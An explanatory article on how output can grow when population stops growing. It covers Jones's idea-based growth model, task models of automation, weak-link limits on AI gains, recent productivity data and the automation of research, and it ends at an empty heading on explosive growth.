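# Automation, productivity and rent-seeking in an economy with a constant population

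## Output growth when the population is constant

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. It can come from more people or from more output per person, and richer countries had both for most of the past two centuries. Birth rates have since fallen so far that many countries can no longer count on population growth, and without it output can rise only if each person produces more. Automation, which means moving tasks from people to machines or software, is the most obvious way to raise output per person. How much richer it makes a society also depends on what people and machines are then used for, because every economy uses some of its resources for rent-seeking, which means trying to win a larger share of what already exists.

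The arithmetic is simple. Write Y for total output, N for population and y for output per person. Then

Y = N × y

and, since the growth rates of two multiplied quantities add up (very nearly, when the rates are small),

growth of Y = growth of N + growth of y.

If the population grows 1% a year and output per person grows 2%, total output grows about 3%. If the population stops growing and output per person still grows 2%, total output grows 2%, but the average person is no poorer as a result. When the population N is constant, all output growth is growth in productivity, meaning output per person.

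This identity holds by definition, so it cannot explain why y grows. It also does not show how population growth affects y. According to most modern growth theories, y has grown partly because N has grown, so if the population stops growing, growth in y may slowly stop as well.

### Constant, shrinking and ageing populations

A stationary population stays the same size. Without migration, births equal deaths each year, which in the long run requires about 2.1 births per woman. News coverage tends to confuse stationary populations with declining or ageing ones.

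The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the UN's main projection in October 2026, projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. The world's population would then be nearly constant late in this century, though most individual countries' populations would not be. In 63 countries and areas, home to 28% of the world's people, the population had already peaked before 2024. This group includes China, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the UN expects its total population to shrink by 14% over thirty years. The UN expects another 48 countries and areas to peak by 2054. It gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% in its 2013 projections.

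Populations respond to birth rates with a long delay. Past growth has left many young women, so the population can keep growing even if families are small. The UN attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, to this youthful age structure. Where the population has already peaked, the number of women of childbearing age will fall by a third by 2054. In 18 countries and areas, the population would probably keep shrinking even if births recovered substantially.

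The UN's dates for the population peak may be much too late. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, put the peak at about 9 billion people around 2056, and think that the world fell below replacement fertility in 2026. The journalist Aris (2026) summarises their evidence in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The two economists also set global replacement nearer to 2.2 births than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's own estimate of world fertility in 2024 was 2.25, so a small disagreement about current fertility moves the peak by three decades. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives a range for 2050 from 8.9 billion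 to more than 10 billion. The shortfall in births is the best-supported part of the case for an early peak. Fertility after 2050 is guesswork, and for world population to stay constant, births would have to rise back to replacement and remain there.

Output per person is output per working-age adult multiplied by the share of working-age adults in the population, so ageing can lower it even when the population is constant. If that share falls from 65% to 60% while each working-age adult produces as much as before, output per person drops by about 8%, which could be mistaken for a fall in productivity. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) therefore argue for comparing ageing countries by output per adult aged 15 to 64, while granting that some people work past 64. A stationary population is older than a growing one with the same life expectancy,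 so a country moving from growth to a constant population goes through decades in which ageing holds down growth in output per person. Once the age mix settles, this effect ends and growth in output per person again depends on making each worker more productive.

### Capital, total factor productivity and ideas

One way to raise output per person is to give people more capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Capital alone cannot keep output per person growing, because each addition raises output by less than the one before, while wear keeps pace with the stock. In the textbook case, where a 1% rise in capital raises output by about a third of 1%, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, but twice as much capital wears out each year. Eventually all of a country's saving goes into replacing worn-out capital, and capital per person stops rising.

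A shrinking population does not escape this in practice, even though fewer people share the remaining machines. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) discusses a model in which it does, but points out that the model's capital never wears out. If capital does wear out, capital per person rises without limit only if the population shrinks faster than capital depreciates. Populations decline by perhaps 1% a year or less, while capital depreciates by 3% to 5% or more. Even an unlimited supply of machines per person gives only finite output if machines are a poor substitute for people. For these reasons, Jones leaves capital out of his model.

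In growth accounting, economists subtract from output growth what extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP) growth. This remainder reflects better techniques and better organisation, but also measurement errors. If TFP grows 1% a year in a constant population, output rises, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. With the one-third weight on capital, output per person ends up growing 1.5% a year. Without TFP growth, capital would eventually stop growing too.

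Over the long run, TFP depends on ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, as bakers can a recipe, which isn't true of a machine or an hour of work. Economists call goods like the recipe *nonrival*, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. A company can double a factory's output by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without inventing the product again. So doubling the people and the buildings doubles the output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it.

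Output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If the number of workers doubles and the number of machines doesn't change, each worker has half as many machines but can still use every discovery. A larger population has more potential discoverers, and their discoveries benefit everyone, so population N affects output per person y.

### The Jones model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, reduces this to two equations. Output is knowledge times people, and the growth rate of knowledge depends on how many people there are and on how much they already know:

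Y = A × N

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−d)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, and output per person equals A. Jones also puts an exponent on A in the output equation, which is set to 1 here and in the calibration further on. The constant α measures how good people are at research. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort: if it is below 1, doubling the number of people less than doubles the flow of discoveries. The difficulty exponent d measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. It is Jones's β, or 1 − φ in other papers. When d is 0, accumulated knowledge doesn't make new ideas harder to find. When d is 3, doubling A cuts the growth rate that a given number of people can achieve to an eighth.

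The model uses Jones's assumption that people discover ideas while they produce goods, so nobody chooses between working and researching. A constant population of any size therefore always finds some new ideas. In Romer's version, firms must find research worth paying for, and research stops if the population is too small to provide a large enough market.

The model's behaviour depends on how N changes. If the population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of knowledge eventually becomes constant. This requires N^λ and A^d to grow at the same rate, so A grows at λn/d a year. With λ = 1, d = 3 and population growth of 1%, knowledge grows by a third of 1% a year. Better research policy or more talented researchers permanently raise the level of knowledge and temporarily speed up its growth, but they do not change the long-run growth rate.

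If the population is constant, α × N^λ is a fixed number, and the growth rate of A falls as A rises. Write g for the growth rate at the start. Then the rate of change of A^d is constant, equal to d × g × A(0)^d per year, so A^d climbs in a straight line, and taking the d-th root gives

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + d × g × t)^(1/d)

with a growth rate at time t of g / (1 + d × g × t). There is no ceiling. Given enough time A passes any level one cares to name. But growth slows all the way. Starting from 1% a year with d = 3, knowledge after 100 years is 4^(1/3), or 1.59 times its starting level, and growth is down to 0.25%. Steady 1% growth would have given 2.72 times.

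If the population falls at a steady rate, the number of discoverers shrinks while discoveries get harder, and knowledge approaches a limit. For a fall of 1% a year and initial growth of 1%, Jones finds that income per person ends up 60% to 90% higher than today's and stays there. The lower figure assumes λ = 1 and d = 3, and the higher one λ = 3/4 and d = 2. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. Total output does worse because, by the identity, the falling population subtracts one percentage point a year from its growth from the start, and growth in output per person no longer offsets this.

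The figures below follow from Jones's equations with λ = 1. In every column, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year.

| Years from the start | Population growing 1% a year, d = 3 | Constant population, d = 3 | Population falling 1% a year, d = 3 | Constant population, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 | 2.72 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 | 7.39 |
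| Growth rate in year 100 | 0.44% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 1% |
| In the very long run | Steady growth of 0.33% | No ceiling, growth tends to zero | Ceiling at 1.59 | Steady growth of 1% |

The number 1.59 appears twice because a population falling 1% a year lives as many people-years over its whole future as a constant population of the same initial size lives in 100 years. With λ = 1, the two therefore do the same amount of discovering. For the first fifty years, the columns for growing, constant and falling populations are close together, so the difference between them hardly matters for planning to 2050.

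The last column shows the older type of theory, which follows Romer (1990) and sets d to zero. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to the number of people, so a constant population sustains constant exponential growth indefinitely and would be little cause for concern. But the theory implies, awkwardly, that a growing population should make growth accelerate without end. It also requires d to be exactly zero, because with any positive value, however small, growth in a constant population eventually slows.

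Slow, unbounded growth with a constant population depends on the assumption that knowledge never wears out. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model with capital, research spending and a stock of knowledge that loses some fraction each year. As in Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth. But if population growth is set to zero in its equations, the steady path has no growth at all, because knowledge stops rising when new ideas only replace the lost ones. For example, if we add a loss of 1% a year to Jones's equation, with d = 3 and initial net growth of 1%, knowledge stops rising at 1.26 times its initial level. It is hard to say how much weight this result deserves. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, whose small population lost technology over thousands of years, and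 Kremer's own view that such losses matter little for the world as a whole. Written records and digital copies make it even more plausible that the loss is small, but even a small constant rate of loss would eventually stop growth.

Ideas cross borders, so the relevant N for a country's living standards is the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas, which may in time be the whole world. Japan's falling population need not put a ceiling on its living standards as long as other countries keep discovering things, but Japan would face a ceiling if their populations shrank too.

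US output per person has grown about 2% a year since the 1950s, several times what the growing-population case predicts for d = 3. But 1.7 of those 2 points came from temporary sources, according to an accounting exercise by Jones quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. For example, the share of people who work in research can rise for a long time, though it cannot exceed 100%. Education has a similar limit. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when Jones was asked whether better-educated people could make up for fewer people in producing ideas, he replied, "Basically, the answer's no."

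### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Much therefore depends on d. The best-known evidence that it is well above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers times research productivity, which is the growth each researcher brings about, and measures both in particular industries, products and firms. Computer chips are the clearest case. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by the same factor.

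*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a review of the controversy, reports that by one measure research productivity in the US economy as a whole has halved about every 13 years. Steady growth then requires the number of researchers to double every 13 years, which a constant population cannot sustain for long. If 1% of people did research today, everybody would have to be doing it in about 86 years.

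Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which knowledge grows gives the values of d that Jones uses, about 3 with λ = 1 and about 2 with λ = 3/4. When population is rising, long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/d, which is roughly one third in both cases.

Bloom and colleagues assume that Jones's equation describes how research produces growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the statistical methods, accepts the estimates as sound if the equation is right and λ is well above zero, but it finds no evidence for the equation in their paper or data. Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers. If the number of researchers had no effect on growth, the ratio would still fall whenever that number rose, and the fall would not show how hard ideas are to find. According to the survey, the US data lend no particular support to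 the claim that more researchers drove TFP growth there.

This does not show that extra researchers are useless. Two smooth trends from one country make it hard to distinguish between these explanations, and US researchers are the wrong group to count if American firms also draw on ideas from abroad. It does mean that d = 3 is an assumption, though one with some evidence behind it. If λ were near zero, population would hardly matter for growth, and the differences between the columns in the table would mostly vanish.

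Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied individual firms and reached the opposite conclusion about ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed US firms over four decades and used patents as a count of ideas. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its labour productivity growth held fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, gives a short version of the thesis, that ideas may just be harder to sell.

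Using US Census Bureau records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return on research spending rose while innovations became obsolete faster. Together, these findings could explain why firms do well out of research while the economy does not. A firm earns a return when its new product displaces a rival's, but the economy gains only the improvement over the old product.

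Patent counts are a doubtful measure of new ideas. Firms also take out patents to block competitors or to gain bargaining power, and a rising count may reflect these motives rather than more ideas. Still, the firm-level work seriously weakens the simple account, because it separates finding an idea from getting growth out of it, while Jones's equation treats these as a single step.

None of this improves the growth outlook for a constant population, since nobody in the dispute denies that research effort has grown enormously while productivity growth has not. It does affect which remedy would work. More researchers, human or artificial, would help directly if ideas are scarce, but if firms already have ideas that they fail to turn into growth, more researchers would only add to the unused ideas. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this doubt about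 treating AI as a large supply of new researchers.

In Jones's equations, N stands for effort, which need not be human. If machines could take over enough of the work of producing goods and finding ideas, effective N could keep growing while the population stayed constant, and the economy would have the same growth prospects as one with a growing population.

Even if automation can sustain productivity growth with a constant population, output might not grow. The equations also assume that everyone's effort goes into making or discovering things. If productivity rose 10% while the share of effort devoted to creating value fell from 90% to 82%, output would be about the same, but more people, money and machines would be used to compete for it. Growth theory alone has little to offer on whether the capture of existing value can absorb the productivity gain.

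## Automating the production of goods and services

Machines usually take over work one task at a time. Combine harvesters replaced people who threshed grain by hand, but farms still need somebody to deal with the bank. Economists use task models to estimate how much this automation adds to the output of a country whose population has stopped growing. In these models, output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one.

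### The task model

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. In its simplest form, output needs a fixed list of equally important tasks, of which machines do a fraction β and people do the rest. Leaving out a constant, output is

Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. Here the weight on capital, about a third in the textbook case, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Automation raises that weight, and growth with it. If A grows 1% a year and the population is constant, output per person eventually grows 1/(1−β)% a year, which is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 2% when they do half.

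Zeira's model fits the historical data poorly. In the model, capital's share of income equals β, the share of tasks done by machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Zeira's formula also implies that growth should have more than tripled over this period, but it did not.

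Aghion, Jones and Jones changed the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to make tasks poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks not yet automated can hold back the whole economy. But they kept the productivity of people and machines at each task constant. Jones and Tonetti later let both change over time, at a different rate for each task.

Within a single task, people and machines are interchangeable in their model, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose that a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 12 parcels, so each parcel costs $2.50. A packing machine that rents for $20 an hour and packs 6 parcels costs $3.33 a parcel, and the firm keeps the worker. Once an improved machine packs 8, the two cost the same, and any further improvement makes the firm switch. If w is the wage, r the hourly cost of the machine, and ψ_K and ψ_L what a machine and a worker produce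 in an hour, the firm uses the machine when

ψ_K / ψ_L ≥ r / w

A machine can replace a worker while it is still slower, provided it costs less per unit of output. If a worker makes 12 units an hour for a wage of $30, and a machine makes 8 units an hour at a cost of $20, both cost $2.50 per unit. Any further improvement in the machine then makes it the cheaper option. A higher wage has the same effect, so a shortage of workers might speed up automation.

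At the moment of the switch a parcel costs $2.50 either way, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later. If the machine gets 5% better each year while people pack parcels no faster than before, after ten years it packs 13 an hour and a parcel costs $1.54. Had the firm kept its workers, the cost would still be $2.50. Jones and Tonetti prove the general result: as long as technology changes gradually, TFP growth is

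baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the growth in people's productivity at their tasks, plus any gains from other sources. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. The formula does not include the number of tasks that switched from people to machines this year.

Automation still matters because it keeps capital's share from falling. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that they make up a shrinking part of total spending, so capital's share falls and further improvements matter less. Automating more tasks raises the share again. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the US, which would explain how β could more than double while capital's share barely changed.

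The gain from switching is zero only if technology improves gradually. If a new machine does a job at half the old cost, the firm saves money immediately. Large, sudden improvements in AI could well produce such savings, which the formula leaves out.

### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output requires every task and is limited by the scarcest ones. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

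The model combines the tasks like this, with α as the weight of each task:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of α × (output of the task)^((σ−1)/σ)

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the formula works like travel time. If a trip has two one-hour legs and the first becomes instantaneous, the trip still takes an hour. Average speed doubles, but it cannot rise further unless the second leg becomes faster.

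For any σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so when a task's output becomes infinite, its term in the sum falls to zero. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. Making a group of tasks with cost share s infinitely productive therefore shrinks the sum from 1 to 1 − s, and undoing the exponent shows that output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

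The software industry is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, the exponent σ/(1−σ) is 1, so infinitely productive software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer". Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti use half of that, a third of GDP, to represent all work a person could do remotely with a computer. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 50%.

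| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Spread over ten years, the 50% gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, about twice the normal US growth rate.

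The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose work is automated produce nothing elsewhere. In a country short of workers, this leaves out much of the benefit. Suppose that cognitive work, other work and capital each account for a third of costs, and that everyone who loses a cognitive job becomes as productive as the people already doing the other work. Output then doubles instead of rising 50% at σ = 0.5, and rises 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3. This is optimistic about retraining, but the formula's assumption that half the workforce produces nothing is very pessimistic.

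The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good for past machines. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give elasticities of 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ, because firms in the data can also move tasks from people to machines.

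The blogger behind Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts the model but thinks that σ will soon matter much less. The blogger argues that if robots and AI can do the remaining human tasks, the weak links will be things like energy supply, which machines can help to expand. The blogger expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labour by about 2030, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. The two sides disagree about how fast machines will take over the remaining human tasks, which data from before general-purpose AI cannot settle. If no such tasks remain, a low σ does not support Jones and Tonetti's case.

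Weak links also increase the damage from failures. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's calculation that output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times more productive, but immediately falls by 68% if they become ten times less productive. Neely's example is Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance, which failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026 and delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews worked around it by hand. The loss depends heavily on σ, and the formula gives 68% at σ = 0.2, 39% at σ = 0.3 and only 8% at σ = 0.5. The formula also leaves out repairs and improvised substitutes, which would limit the damage after the first shock.

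### When machines can do every task

If people must always do 5% of the tasks, making the other 95% infinitely productive multiplies output by about 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, or by 20 when it is 0.5. After that, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of these tasks are looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

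If machines can do all the tasks, the outcome is completely different. Extra capital normally adds less and less because each worker can only use so many machines. Once the machines need no workers, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output is then

Y = B × K

where B is output per unit of capital, and it grows at

saving rate × B − depreciation rate

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and has 2.5 times as much capital as annual output. If machines alone could maintain that ratio, B, the annual output per unit of capital, would be 0.4, and output would grow 3% a year for as long as people kept saving, even with a constant population and no new ideas. But people still do a lot of the work in today's economy, so machines on their own might well produce less per unit of capital. If B were 0.25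 or lower, all the saving would go into replacing worn-out machines and growth would stop. Full automation therefore makes growth without people possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B keeps rising because machines keep improving, growth speeds up without limit.

The economist Klaus Prettner reaches a similar result without splitting work into tasks. Prettner divides capital into the traditional kind, such as buildings and assembly lines, which needs workers, and automation capital, such as robots, which does the same job as workers:

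Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1−α)

Here P is automation capital and α is the weight on traditional capital. When P is zero, a constant L eventually brings growth to a halt. When robots are worth building, P can grow however few people there are. Over time L becomes a tiny part of L + P, and the economy runs almost entirely on capital, which it can keep building. Workers earn no more than the robots that could replace them, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Output per person would keep rising, but most people would benefit only if they owned capital or otherwise received part of its income.

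How much people save then becomes very important. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, one of the two economists who expect an early peak in world population. In the model, the economy grows 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds to automation, and households that live hand to mouth lose heavily. These rates are too far apart to be much use as a forecast, but they show that growth from capital alone would depend on who receives the income from machines and whether they reinvest it.

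### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to ask how much of US growth since 1950 came from automation. Official statistics give output, capital, labour and income shares for private business, where TFP grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They do not show which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks that each industry needs and that people could do in principle. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The averages imply that businesses moved about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks to machines each year.

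When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on fewer, and since the tasks are poor substitutes, output per worker rises. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or about 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3. The model's measure of labour productivity grew only 2.3% a year. Automation therefore accounts for all of this growth, leaving none to attribute to people getting better at their tasks or to any other source of progress. For TFP to have grown at 1.2% a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

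This step also assumes that the tasks businesses automate take, on average, at least as much labour as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data.

They then imagine that businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones as fast as they actually did. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, because the machines' tasks would have become extremely cheap, and at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In practice, researchers would probably have turned to helping workers do their tasks better, and the loss would have been smaller.

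The estimated loss of TFP growth from the freeze has changed a lot between versions of the paper. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti reported that the freeze would have removed all later TFP growth, with a calculated loss of 134%. The loss could exceed 100% because everything other than automation appeared to have lowered productivity. In February, the estimate was "around half", according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk at Princeton. The March version gives the 87% figure. Most of the change from January to March comes from the lower value of σ, which reduces the growth attributed to each automated task.

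| US private business, 1950–2023 | January 2026 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main value of σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| The same at the lowest σ tested | 45% (σ = 0) | 57% (σ = 0.1) |
| Machines' lead if the automation rate is half ChatGPT's estimate | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost in that case | 45% | Left blank |

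In the March version, halving the automation rate cuts the machines' lead to only 0.1 points. Multiplied by capital's share of income, that comes to about 0.04 points of growth a year, so automation would account for as little as 3% or 4% of TFP growth. The automation rate is also the least reliable number in the study. ChatGPT's judgements about how much factory or office work machines did in 1957 are limited by the written record, and Jones and Tonetti did not check them against independent measurements. In January they called this the key "weak link" in their results.

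Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, half in retail and software, and only 20% in computer manufacturing. In farming, a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated 28%. Farms already spent a large part of their budgets on capital, and machines' advantage over people was smallest in farming.

Jones and Tonetti published the newest version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026. It appears to use a still lower σ. The 68% loss that Neely reported a day later matches σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor also attributed to the paper in July. If the rest of the method is the same as in March, the share of growth lost would be between 57% and 87%, and automating any single group of tasks would bring even smaller gains. It is reasonable to think that machines improve faster than people and that moving work to them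 has been a major source of growth, but the evidence does not support any precise percentage. Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

### Forecasts for AI and measured productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect over the next decade also start from tasks. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in TFP equals the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14.4%. This gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

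Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year, disputing several of Acemoglu's empirical choices and putting the gain in TFP growth at about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.5 points to growth in output per person. In a country with a constant population, Acemoglu's figure would therefore add about 0.1 points a year to growth, and Aghion and Bunel's would add about one point. If output per person in a rich country were growing 1% a year, the first would raise that growth rate by about a tenth and the second would double it.

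The dispute is mostly about the share of tasks that AI affects and how much it saves on each. Both forecasts rely on evidence from 2024 or earlier, when AI systems could do much less. The share of tasks that AI can now help with is surely larger than Acemoglu's figure, though firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which is above both 2024 forecasts but far below the 30% or more that Bayesian Investor expects by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to the importance economists give to weak links.

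US productivity figures for late 2026 are good but not extraordinary. They measure output per hour worked in businesses outside farming, not TFP or output per person. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate on 5 November, which showed productivity rising at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put the rise from a year earlier at 2.1%. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, revised these figures to 4.9% and 2.4%.

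Quarterly productivity growth varies too much to show a trend. Since late 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. The improvement over the previous cycle is about as large as the gain that Aghion and Bunel forecast, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain all of it. Output per hour also rises when businesses buy more equipment or run their existing workers and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running workers and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, when the headline rate for the last quarter was 1.8%.

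Productivity growth has been weakest in manufacturing, where machines have been replacing workers the longest. Manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the task model, labour's share falls when firms move tasks to machines faster than the machines' work gets cheaper, though higher profit margins would also lower it.

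## Automating research

In Jones's equation, growth fades in a constant population because discoveries keep getting harder to make while the number of people stays the same. Automating factories and offices raises output but doesn't directly speed up discovery. Machines that do research would increase research effort without more people, so they are the most direct substitute for population growth.

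### Growth with a constant number of scientists

Aghion and colleagues model research in the same way as production, as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines already help economists to type papers, search libraries and solve equations, and they help biologists to sequence genomes. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so once machines have made their own tasks plentiful, research goes only as fast as people can do the rest. Research effort is then C × S, where S is the number of scientists and C is a multiplier that rises as the scientists concentrate on fewer tasks. Steady growth requires C × S to grow as fast as A^d, so

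long-run growth of A = (g_C + g_S) / d

where g_C and g_S are the growth rates of C and S. If the share of research tasks that people do shrinks by a fraction θ each year, then

g_C = θ / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, the arithmetic again works like travel time. Suppose machines cover some legs of a journey instantly and scientists cover the rest. If machines take over half of the remaining legs, the scientists have half as far to go, and with twice as many of them on each leg, they go twice as fast. The journey takes a quarter of the time, so research effort quadruples.

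If people's share of the tasks shrinks 1% a year, it halves in about 70 years. Quadrupling in that time is growth of 2% a year, the value the formula gives for g_C. With d = 3 and a constant number of scientists, knowledge then grows 0.67% a year. Without automation, the number of scientists would have to grow 2% a year for knowledge to grow as fast. At σ = 0.3, g_C is 1.4% and knowledge grows 0.48% a year.

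Growth lasts only as long as machines keep taking over tasks. If they take over one batch and stop, research effort rises once and growth fades as before, but knowledge ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. Doubling research effort once, for example, eventually leaves knowledge 26% higher. The figures below apply these rules to Jones's equation with a constant population and d = 3. Knowledge starts at 1 and would initially grow 1% a year without the one-off doubling.

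| Years from the start | No automation | One-off doubling of effort | Human share falls 1% a year, σ = 0.3 | Human share falls 1% a year, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 2.20 |
| 200 | 1.91 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 4.33 |
| Growth rate in year 100 | 0.25% | 0.29% | 0.54% | 0.70% |
| Growth in the very long run | Tends to zero | Tends to zero | 0.48% | 0.67% |

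The last two columns assume that machines never become the scarce input. Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote that this requires capital per researcher to grow faster than C. In their model, capital grows as fast as output, and with a constant population output grows only as fast as knowledge. In the σ = 0.5 example, knowledge grows 0.67% a year, well below the required 2%. The condition then holds only if d is below 1. At d = 3, research would eventually run short of machines and growth would fade, unless the machines also got better at their research tasks by about 1.3% a year.

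Computing easily meets that requirement. Aghion and colleagues compare a 1943 code-breaking machine with the fastest computer of 2016, and the speeds they give imply an improvement of more than 40% a year. Telescopes, clinical trials and test plants have improved far more slowly, so the formula is more reliable for research that mostly needs calculation.

### Conditions for explosive growth

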